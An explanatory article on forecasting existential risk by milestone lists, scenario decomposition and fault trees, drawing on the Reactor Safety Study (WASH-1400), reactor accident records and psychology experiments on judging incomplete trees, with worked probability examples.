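# Milestone lists and exhaustive scenario decomposition as methods for forecasting existential risks

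## What milestone lists and scenario decompositions are

Milestone lists and exhaustive scenario decompositions are two methods for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A milestone list sets out events on a path to the catastrophe and gives each one a probability or a date. An exhaustive scenario decomposition divides all possible futures into scenarios that do not overlap, then adds up the risk across them. Both methods replace one question that nobody can answer from experience with several smaller ones, some of which have evidence behind them. Much of the technique comes from safety engineering, and researchers have since applied it to nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI.

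### Why existential risk resists ordinary forecasting

Forecasters normally earn trust by making many forecasts that can be checked. If a weather forecaster often puts the chance of rain at one in six, anyone can check whether it rained about one time in six. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction has never happened and nobody would be left afterwards to score them. Humanity's survival so far is also hard to interpret as evidence about the risk, because nobody could have observed any other outcome.

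A long record does help with natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that, given the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed, the chance of natural extinction in any given year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are too new for this kind of argument. In a review of the research, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) argue that every extinction risk faces at least one of three obstacles to a robust probability estimate: the event is extremely rare, it has no precedent, or it would arise from several threats interacting.

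A good record on other questions cannot simply replace the missing one either. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record on scored short-term questions, but their success falls markedly on questions more than a year ahead, according to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020). Beard, Rowe and Fox also see no obvious way to find out whether accuracy about the near future carries over to the distant future.

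Because people have so little to base these estimates on, the way a question is asked can change the answer a lot. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute first showed respondents examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

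Forecasters break the question into parts so that they can use data that exist for some of them. There are no statistics on human extinction, but astronomers have counts of asteroids and laboratories have records of accidental infections. Writing out the steps also shows a forecaster's reasoning, so critics can object to a particular step instead of only to the total. It can also show where two forecasters disagree. Suppose both give the first two steps of a three-step path probabilities of 50% and 40%, but one gives the last step 5% and the other 90%. Their totals are 1% and 18%, and the difference comes entirely from the last step.

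### Steps, indicators and scenarios

The entries on a milestone list can be necessary steps or indicators. A necessary step must occur for the catastrophe to happen by the route described. For example, an asteroid must be on course for Earth to destroy civilisation. An indicator makes the catastrophe more or less likely but is not required for it. Beard and colleagues mention two such events that people could usefully bet on: a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit, and a non-state group detonating a nuclear weapon.

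A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of necessary steps, because if one step fails, that route is closed. Multiplying by an indicator's probability is a mistake, because the indicator's absence lowers the risk without removing it.

Lists also differ in whether they give probabilities or dates. A list with probabilities is used to estimate how likely the whole path is to be completed, usually within some period. A list with dates gives a date for each event but not the probability that they will all happen, so it can easily look more confident than its author is. If three independent steps each have a 50% chance of happening by their dates, the chance that all three happen on time is only one in eight. Dates are useful, though, because readers can check the early ones against events long before the final step is due.

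Scenario decomposition follows what forecasters and consultants call the "mutually exclusive, collectively exhaustive" principle. The scenarios must cover every possible future without overlapping, or adding their probabilities will leave some futures out or count some twice. Overlap is a problem when the scenarios are causes of catastrophe, because causes can combine. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of a world recovering from nuclear war that lacks the resources to divert an asteroid. A forecaster needs a rule for such cases, such as classifying each catastrophe by whichever cause struck first.

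Making a list of scenarios exhaustive is even harder. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined a risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequences. They took seriously the objection that any such list is incomplete and that the dangerous scenarios are the ones nobody thought of. In response, they added a residual category, an "other" scenario that covers everything not listed elsewhere. They admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but argued that it turns a vague worry into a question with a numerical answer. The analyst always has at least one piece of evidence about this category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet, since otherwise it would be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, then determines how much that fact should change the category's probability.

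For existential risk, a record without catastrophes is weak evidence that unlisted dangers are unlikely. Engineers can pool the operating years of many similar machines, but there is only one humanity to observe. Suppose unlisted dangers created by modern technology carried a risk of 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. The chance of going eighty years without a catastrophe would still be 92%, so doing so would be little evidence against a risk that high. The probability of "other" therefore remains largely a matter of judgement.

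People tend to misjudge the probability of "other" even on familiar subjects. In *The "Other" Option*, a chapter from a forecasting course, Steinhardt describes predicting which NBA player would have the highest scoring average over one week. He named five stars and left 23% for everyone else. Neither of that week's top two scorers was on his list, and he later decided that "other" should have had 60–70%. His fix was to sort all the players into classes. Each of the 30 teams has a best player, and his list included only five of those 30. If each of the five was three times as likely to win as each of the other 25, the five together had a 37.5% chance, and counting the teams' second-best players would lower it further. A check against 18 weeks of an earlier season also supported a higher probability for "other", since none of that season's top six scorers led in eight of those weeks.

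Some questions have a small remainder. Steinhardt thought that everything outside the three leading films at the weekend box office might deserve as little as 1%. But in both of his cases he could find a full list of the candidates, and no full list exists of the ways humanity could end. How finely a forecaster divides the list also affects the forecast, because people tend to give a possibility more total probability when its parts are listed separately, which is called the unpacking effect.

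### The arithmetic

Nearly all the calculations use three rules of probability. P(A) is the probability of A, and P(B | A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. All the numbers below are invented.

The chain rule covers necessary steps. The probability that several events all happen is the product of each one's probability given all the earlier ones:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

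Suppose the chance that a large asteroid is on course for Earth is 1 in 1,000. If one is, the probability that attempts to deflect it fail is 0.5. If they fail, the probability that civilisation never recovers is 0.2. The probability that all three happen is the product of these numbers, 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The law of total probability covers scenarios. For scenarios S₁, S₂ and so on that do not overlap and leave nothing out, the probability of a catastrophe C is

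P(C) = P(S₁) × P(C | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(C | S₂) + …

Suppose a forecaster divides the possibilities for a century into three scenarios: a great-power war (20% likely), armed rivalry without war (50%), and everything else (30%). If the forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe in these scenarios at 10%, 2% and 1% respectively, the total risk is 2% + 1% + 0.3%, or 3.3%. If the risk in "everything else" were 10% instead of 1%, the total would be 6%, so a careless guess about the residual category can nearly double the answer.

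The same rule applies to indicators. Suppose an indicator has a 20% chance of appearing, and the risk is 13% if it appears and 3% if it does not. The overall risk is then (0.2 × 13%) + (0.8 × 3%), or 5%. If the indicator never appears, the forecaster lowers the estimate from 5% to 3%.

The remaining rule gives the probability that at least one of several events happens. For independent events, meaning events whose occurrence does not change one another's probability, it is easiest to work out the chance that none happens and subtract it from one:

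P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

If three dangers are independent and have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 16.2%. Adding the probabilities gives 17%, which is right only if no two of the dangers can happen together. If the smaller dangers arise only when the largest does, the chance is 10%.

In a conjunctive model, the catastrophe requires all of the conditions, while in a disjunctive model any one is enough. Real disasters usually mix the two. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that the probability of disaster can't be higher than that of the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, or lower than that of the most likely condition in a disjunctive one. The choice of model therefore partly determines the estimate before anyone assigns probabilities.

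To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the failure at the top and works back to its possible causes, joining them with "and" gates where all the causes are needed and "or" gates where one is enough. (An event tree works forward from a first mishap to its possible outcomes.) Suppose a disaster can happen in two ways. One needs a leak, with probability 0.2, and then a failed alarm, with probability 0.5 given the leak. The other needs only a fire, with probability 0.05. The "and" gate gives the first route a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the two routes are independent, the "or" gate gives a total of 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. The analyst can also use the tree to compare precautions. Halving the chance that the alarm fails lowers the total to 9.75%, while halving the chance of fire lowers it to 12.25%.

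### When the steps depend on one another

The word "given" in the chain rule is easy to overlook, and ignoring it can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose the world is equally likely to be "hard", meaning that danger is difficult to avoid, or "easy", and nobody knows which. Three steps lead to a catastrophe. Each has probability 0.9 in a hard world and 0.1 in an easy one, and the steps are independent within each kind of world. Each step taken alone then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

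A forecaster who multiplies these gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The true figure comes from working through each kind of world separately:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 0.365

That is 36.5%, almost three times as much. The chain rule gives the same answer when the forecaster applies it properly. The first step happening raises the probability that the world is a hard one from 50% to 90%, so the second step has probability 0.82. After two steps the third has probability 0.89, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 is again 0.365.

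The error grows with the length of the list. With ten such steps, multiplying the separate probabilities gives about 0.1%, while the true figure is 17.4%. For "or" gates, assuming independence overstates the probability. It gives an 87.5% chance that at least one of the three steps happens, when the true chance is 63.5%. Dependence can also be negative. For example, an early accident may frighten people into taking precautions that make the later steps less likely, in which case multiplying the separate probabilities overstates the probability of the whole chain.

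In a well-known case from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won. One upset doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but Silver later conceded that the figure had been far too low, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between the stages. Critics of long lists use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching too low a probability by multiplying many estimates that are not properly conditional on earlier stages, or by including stages that are not required.

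Even when the conditions are specified correctly, uncertainty builds up along a chain. If each of three steps could plausibly have a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the product could lie anywhere from 0.001 to 0.125. titotal sees this as one reason why published estimates of existential risk spread over several orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues caution that multiplying all the low ends together, and all the high ends, exaggerates the spread, because several extreme values seldom coincide. They also point out that, in surveys, multiplying the median answers for each step can give a result quite different from the group's median answer for the whole chain.

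### How two reviews rate the methods

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel made the most notable early comparison, in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (2013). In one method they considered, the assessor divides the risk by cause into mutually exclusive threats, then estimates how likely each is to occur and how likely it would be to prove existential. In another, the assessor imagines one way in which humanity goes extinct and considers how representative that story is of all possible futures and of the futures that end in extinction. The assessor repeats this with new stories until they seem to exhaust the space of extinction scenarios, or at least a large part of it, and then estimates the share of all futures that end in extinction. This procedure keeps attention on what it would take to kill everyone, but it stops when the assessor runs out of ideas, as Steinhardt did after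 five basketball players.

Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods on nine criteria, including effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other contexts. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) reports that Tonn and Stiefel found strengths and weaknesses in every method, gave no overall ranking, and proposed showing a panel of experts the results of all the methods before asking for overall judgements. Rowe and Beard objected that the methods suit different purposes, and that pooling them risks applying a result in the wrong context.

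Beard, Rowe and Fox surveyed 67 published estimates and judged the methods by four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is. Uncertainty is how well it handles and expresses doubt. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is its value for policy and communication. Simple chains of conditional probabilities fall under what they call toy models, which they rate together with extrapolation from historical data.

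| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| One person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |

The low marks for toy models are partly based on experience. Two groups of researchers applied the same chain to the risk from laboratory work on influenza, and their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Fault trees can represent a more complicated system, but they deal poorly with parts that depend on one another or fail from a common cause. Rowe and Beard describe a further weakness, which is that the analyst may miss a cause or treat a whole combination of events as necessary when part of it would be enough.

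Bayesian networks represent how events depend on one another. The analyst draws arrows from causes to effects and gives each event a table of its probabilities under every combination of its causes. The example of hard and easy worlds above is a very small Bayesian network, with three arrows running from the kind of world to the three steps. Someone has to supply many conditional probabilities, though, and where there is little evidence the results depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. In 2020, Beard and colleagues knew of no direct application of Bayesian networks to existential risk.

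The ratings are informal opinions and not very stable. Two years earlier, Rowe and Beard had rated extrapolation from data "High" for rigour, though they defined rigour somewhat differently. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, accepted the general pattern. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he observed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use. He also thought that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final number.

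Baum's more serious complaint was that most of the surveyed studies gave the probability of an event such as a nuclear war, but not the probability that its effects would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Omitting this necessary last step can outweigh every other error in the chain. If a war has a 10% chance of happening and one such war in a hundred would end civilisation for good, the existential risk from war is 0.1%.

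## Reactor accident trees and the experiments on judging them

Nuclear engineers had to forecast an unprecedented disaster decades before researchers on existential risk did. By the mid-1970s, American commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting their fuel, so nobody could estimate the chance of a meltdown by counting past ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated it by tracing thousands of possible accidents and adding up the probabilities of those that mattered. Beard and colleagues describe the same approach to existential risk, which treats an unprecedented event as the end of a chain of events that have precedents. Reactors have kept running since 1975, so anyone can compare the study's forecast with what happened.

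Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed the work, which took about 60 people three years. It began under the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power and badly wanted a reassuring answer. Earlier estimates had varied widely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two from the 1960s. One contractor, with very little operating data, put the chance of a major accident at no more than 1 in 500 for each year a reactor ran. The other estimate combined judgement with failure data and ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. Many experts assumed a figure of one in a million, and Rasmussen gave about the same figure in 1973, before his team had done much work on its fault trees.

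### How the team built its trees

Rasmussen's team reasoned from physics that a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, which happens only if the fuel produces more heat than the plant removes. Shutting the reactor down does not by itself prevent melting, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The team held that a dangerous imbalance could arise in only two ways. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or vessel breaks and the cooling water escapes. In a "transient", some disturbance requires the reactor to shut down, and then either the shutdown or the cooling fails. The top level of this decomposition is exhaustive because it rests on physics, but the lower levels, which list what might break a pipe or stop a pump, are exhaustive only if the analysts thought of every cause.

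For each starting event, the team drew an event tree. After a large pipe break, for example, the outcome depends in turn on electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. Each of the four either works or fails, which gives 16 paths. None of the other systems can work without power, so the team removed the forks that follow a power failure, which eliminated about half the paths.

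The team used a fault tree to estimate the probability of failure at most of the forks. The safety systems need both alternating current, which drives them, and direct current, which controls them. Losing either is enough to cut their power, so an "or" gate joins the two supplies. If each supply fails with probability 0.001, the systems lose power with a probability of almost 0.002. The alternating current fails only if the grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so an "and" gate joins those two. The team kept breaking failures down in this way until it reached pumps, valves and switches for which it had failure records.

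Reactors had not operated long enough to establish most of these failure rates, so the team borrowed data from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants. The high end of the range for a typical rate was 10 or 100 times the low end. The team used a computer to draw random values from these ranges repeatedly and estimate how uncertain the results were.

The team also counted human error and maintenance, which earlier fault trees had often omitted. In some circumstances, an operator had a 1 in 100 chance of failing to open a manual valve, while a fault in the valve had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping it closed. A pump that is out of service for an hour of testing every week is unavailable 0.6% of the time, which is a high failure rate for nuclear equipment.

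### From a power cut to a meltdown

One of the more important sequences began with a power cut. Experience showed that a plant lost its outside power about once in five years, or 0.2 times a year. A power cut also disables the normal means of removing heat, so the reactor then depends on a backup, the auxiliary feedwater system. The fault tree gave a probability of 0.00015 that this backup fails after a power cut. The operators can still save the core if they get outside power back within about an hour, but there is a 0.2 probability that they won't. The frequency of a meltdown by this route is therefore

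0.2 a year × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 a year

or about 1 in 170,000 reactor-years.

The middle number is conditional on the power cut. When outside power is available, the backup fails with probability 0.00004. The backup is less reliable in a power cut because its electric pumps then need the emergency diesels, and two reactors at the plant the team studied shared one of those diesels. If the team had used the smaller number, its answer would have been too low by a factor of almost four.

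The event tree continues beyond the meltdown. About half the time, power returns between one and three hours after the cut, soon enough to run the equipment that limits the release of radioactivity. Meltdowns in which power does not return by then have a frequency of 3 in a million a year. In about 60% of those, pressure bursts the containment building, so the frequency of a large release by this route is about 2 in a million a year. Rasmussen's team thus estimated both the chance and the severity of an accident. Baum found that most studies of existential risk do not estimate both.

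Added together, the sequences gave a meltdown frequency of 6 in 100,000 a year for pressurised-water reactors and 3 in 100,000 for boiling-water reactors, the two types then in commercial use in the United States. The team gave the average as 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, and thought the true figure would almost certainly not exceed its upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. Small leaks and transients contributed much more to the meltdown frequency than the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident designers had worried about most. Wellock thinks the study's lasting value lay in results like this, which surprised even Rasmussen.

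### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The study's executive summary, written for the public, compared reactors with other dangers. It said that with 100 reactors operating, an accident that killed 1,000 people would be about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many, with a chance of one in a million a year. Critics objected to setting such uncertain calculations beside well-measured risks such as air crashes. In 1977, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over as regulator, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

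The group approved of the method but not of how Rasmussen's team had applied it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error ranges were too narrow. They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. Other errors overstated the risk. For instance, the study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk of a meltdown was well below the upper limit already set by experience. Interviewed on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

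The study had defenders too. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, though it found the error ranges too small by a factor of 13. The company had helped put the numbers into the original trees, so it was not a neutral judge. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) cites a milder conclusion from the electricity industry's research institute, that the study had perhaps understated its error ranges but not necessarily by much.

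In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sided with the Lewis group. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, accepted that the peer review had been inadequate, and said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation, still quotes that last statement.

Two months later, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at a Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident combined a transient, a small loss of coolant and human error. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the regulator paid too little attention to all three, even though Rasmussen's team had found them important. Little radioactivity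 escaped, which fitted the Rasmussen study's conclusion that most meltdowns would do limited harm outside the plant.

According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the accident rescued the study's reputation, and the method now has a major role in the commission's regulation. But the accident supported the study's list of dangers more than its overall estimate of meltdown frequency. Lewis and colleagues had counted some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest American reactors. If the true frequency was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in that record was about 1.5%. At the study's upper bound, it was about 9%.

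### The record since then

The forecast's accuracy depends on which accidents one counts. The usual list is Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five. Longer lists also include older or experimental designs in which some fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States.

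| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed frequency | Number expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial accidents | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |
| World, usual list, by accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| World, usual list, by reactor | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
| World, with the four older accidents | 7 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 |

The record suggests the central estimate was several times too low, but the record is too short to prove this. Even if the true frequency was 1 in 20,000, there was an 8% chance of three or more accidents worldwide and a 22% chance of at least one in the United States. All the observed frequencies except the last are below the study's upper bound of 1 in 3,300. Counting Fukushima as three accidents makes the forecast look worse, but the three meltdowns had the same cause, so they are not independent evidence.

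Critics disagree about whether the comparison is fair. Rasmussen's team studied two American water-cooled plants, while Chernobyl had a Soviet graphite-moderated reactor without a Western-style containment building. Reactors have also changed since 1975, partly because of the study. Its trees showed that a fault in certain valves was the main contributor to the meltdown risk of pressurised-water reactors, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it, according to Lewis and colleagues. A forecast that leads people to remove the dangers it identifies should turn out too high, so the actual record looks worse for the study.

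The industry's more recent estimates are lower than the 1975 one and fit the accident record less well. Suvrat Raju argued in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the accidents rule these estimates out, even after allowing for reasonable differences in safety between regions and periods. The world's reactors have run for over 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without another meltdown, but this is weak evidence of improvement, because the chance of a run that long without one would be about 40% even at the earlier rate of 1 in 6,700 reactor-years.

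### Common causes and missing branches

Safety engineers rely heavily on duplication. If a pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and a second pump fails independently at the same rate, both fail together only once in a million times. But if a flood or a defect in a batch of parts also disables both pumps once in every 10,000 times, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if they only failed independently. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single cause a common-cause failure.

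In a dispute that began in 1969, General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down during a transient at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that E. P. Epler, who advised the government's reactor safety committee, had estimated that shutdown systems fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Epler had allowed for causes that could disable several components at once, such as electrical fires and manufacturing defects. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

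Rasmussen's team looked for common causes of failure at every stage. Where the failure of one system would disable another, the team set the second system's probability of failure to one. It also recalculated the results on the assumption that all parts of one type in a system could fail together. The results hardly changed, because single failures already accounted for most of the risk. But this kind of check covers only the equipment in the tree, so it can't reveal an outside event that the analyst has left out or dismissed.

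The team considered earthquakes, floods, storms and aircraft crashes, and concluded that design rules kept their contribution to the risk small. It left sabotage out of the calculation. Lewis and colleagues doubted that fires and earthquakes mattered so little. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, and the operators had to improvise.

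In the much worse case of Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami it caused flooded the diesel generators. The accident was much like the power-cut sequence above, except that one earthquake caused nearly all the steps. Suppose a wave big enough to flood the generators strikes a certain coastal plant once in 1,000 years and always causes a meltdown. The plant's meltdown frequency is then at least 1 in 1,000 a year, more than 150 times the figure for the power-cut sequence, no matter how reliable the pumps are.

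Rasmussen's team conceded that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but thought it had probably not missed one that would change the total risk much. Lewis and colleagues replied that completeness in the mathematical sense is impossible, and that analysts must show that everything they have omitted adds little to the risk. This is at least a reasonable demand for reactors, because engineers know what a plant contains and can inspect it. Forecasters who divide existential risk by cause, or draw fault trees for AI, have no similar list of components they can use to check for omissions.

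### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A fault tree has no branch for a mistake in the tree itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that when a calculation gives a very low probability, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the result. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The calculation gives only P(X | A). What people need to know is

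P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This is the law of total probability with two scenarios, and "not A" is a residual category for everything that might be wrong with the argument.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

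0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues defended the 1 in 1,000 figure with evidence about how often experts make mistakes. One analysis of biomedical papers implied that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, despite having every reason to be careful. A safety argument with more steps is also more likely to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists used an argument of around 30 steps to estimate that the risk of it destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would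 be 0.3%.

That argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be here to notice if it had not. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, a flawed argument could have understated the risk by much more than it could have overstated it. They calculate that the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million even if there is a 90% chance that their own paper is wrong.

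The weak point is P(X | not A), because evidence about mistakes in general is little help in estimating the danger when a particular argument fails. If the reader in the example had set it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would have been only two in a billion. The formula therefore shows that a tiny estimate is unreliable, but it can't supply a better one. Independent arguments help more, because all of them would have to fail before there was any danger. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued first that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have done harm if they were dangerous. Finally, the physicists used the survival of very dense stars to show that even stable, neutral black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

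The correction is much smaller for a number like the one in WASH-1400. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the study was badly wrong, and that in that case the true frequency was 1 in 2,000. The combined estimate would be about 1 in 10,500, roughly double the original.

### How people judge an incomplete tree

The arguments over WASH-1400 led psychologists to ask whether people notice when a fault tree leaves something out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share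 should have risen by the total share that people who saw the full tree gave those branches.

| Tree shown | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 7.8% | – |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

People assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% in the first shortened tree. Professional mechanics made the same mistake, although they knew what the tree had left out.

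Hirt and Castellan (1988) offered a more charitable explanation in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*. The branches are vague, so when the battery branch is missing, someone might reasonably count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. This could explain part of the effect, but it works less well for a missing branch such as vandalism, which resembles none of the others.

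Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a general account of this unpacking effect in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, written s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

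P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of A brings more evidence to mind, so the parts together usually have more support than A does. Suppose A has support of 6 and B has 4, so people give A a probability of 60%. If A's three parts have support of 4, 3 and 3 when listed separately, their total is 10, and A's probability rises to 10/14, or 71%, although only the description of A has changed.

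In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a given cause. The students' average estimate for natural causes was 58%. When the question split these into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the three estimates totaled 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% to a total of 53% when the question split them into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. The true figures were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural causes, so splitting made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes much less accurate.

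A forecaster can't correct for the effect simply by listing more or fewer causes, because it also depends on which causes are listed. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* that naming unusual examples of a category can lower its judged probability, perhaps because people then think about the unusual cases and forget the common ones.

### Whether decomposition makes estimates more accurate

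None of these experiments shows whether breaking up a question gives a better answer than guessing directly. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested this for numerical quantities in *Judgmental Decomposition*. Some people estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated several parts and multiplied them. The researchers first reanalysed two older studies, where decomposition had helped on nine problems whose answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure of, but not on six more ordinary ones. They then ran experiments with 280 people and ten problems and found the same pattern. On the ordinary problems, decomposition often made the estimates worse.

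The reason is that errors in the parts carry over into their product. Suppose that each of three parts is typically wrong by a factor of two, and that the errors are independent. Some will cancel out, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 100, but worse than one that is within 50%. If all three errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of eight. Decomposition therefore helps most when people know much more about the parts than about the whole, as engineers knew much more about pumps than about meltdowns.

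The evidence for decomposition is less encouraging when people have to express their uncertainty as well as a best guess. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked people for probability distributions, which show how likely different values are. Building these distributions from parts did not make them more accurate or better calibrated.

AI forecasters allow much larger tests, since researchers can put the same questions to a model in many forms. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on four language models, then tried more elaborate prompts and added two reasoning models. Most prompts made almost no difference, though reminders to consider how often similar events had happened helped slightly. Telling a model to use Bayesian reasoning made its forecasts markedly worse.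 This is another case in which a more explicit calculation gave a less accurate forecast, although Bayesian reasoning is not quite the same as multiplying the probabilities of the steps on a path, and much stronger models have since replaced those tested.

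## Estimating the probability of nuclear war

Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, in 1945. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note that this gives a rate of one nuclear war in 72 years, but they don't trust it as a forecast. Only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945, so no other country could retaliate in kind. Analysts have therefore used the reactor engineers' approach and estimated the steps that would lead to a war. This is harder to do for nuclear war because engineers can test whether a pump works, while the decisive steps towards war are choices that a few people would make under great pressure.

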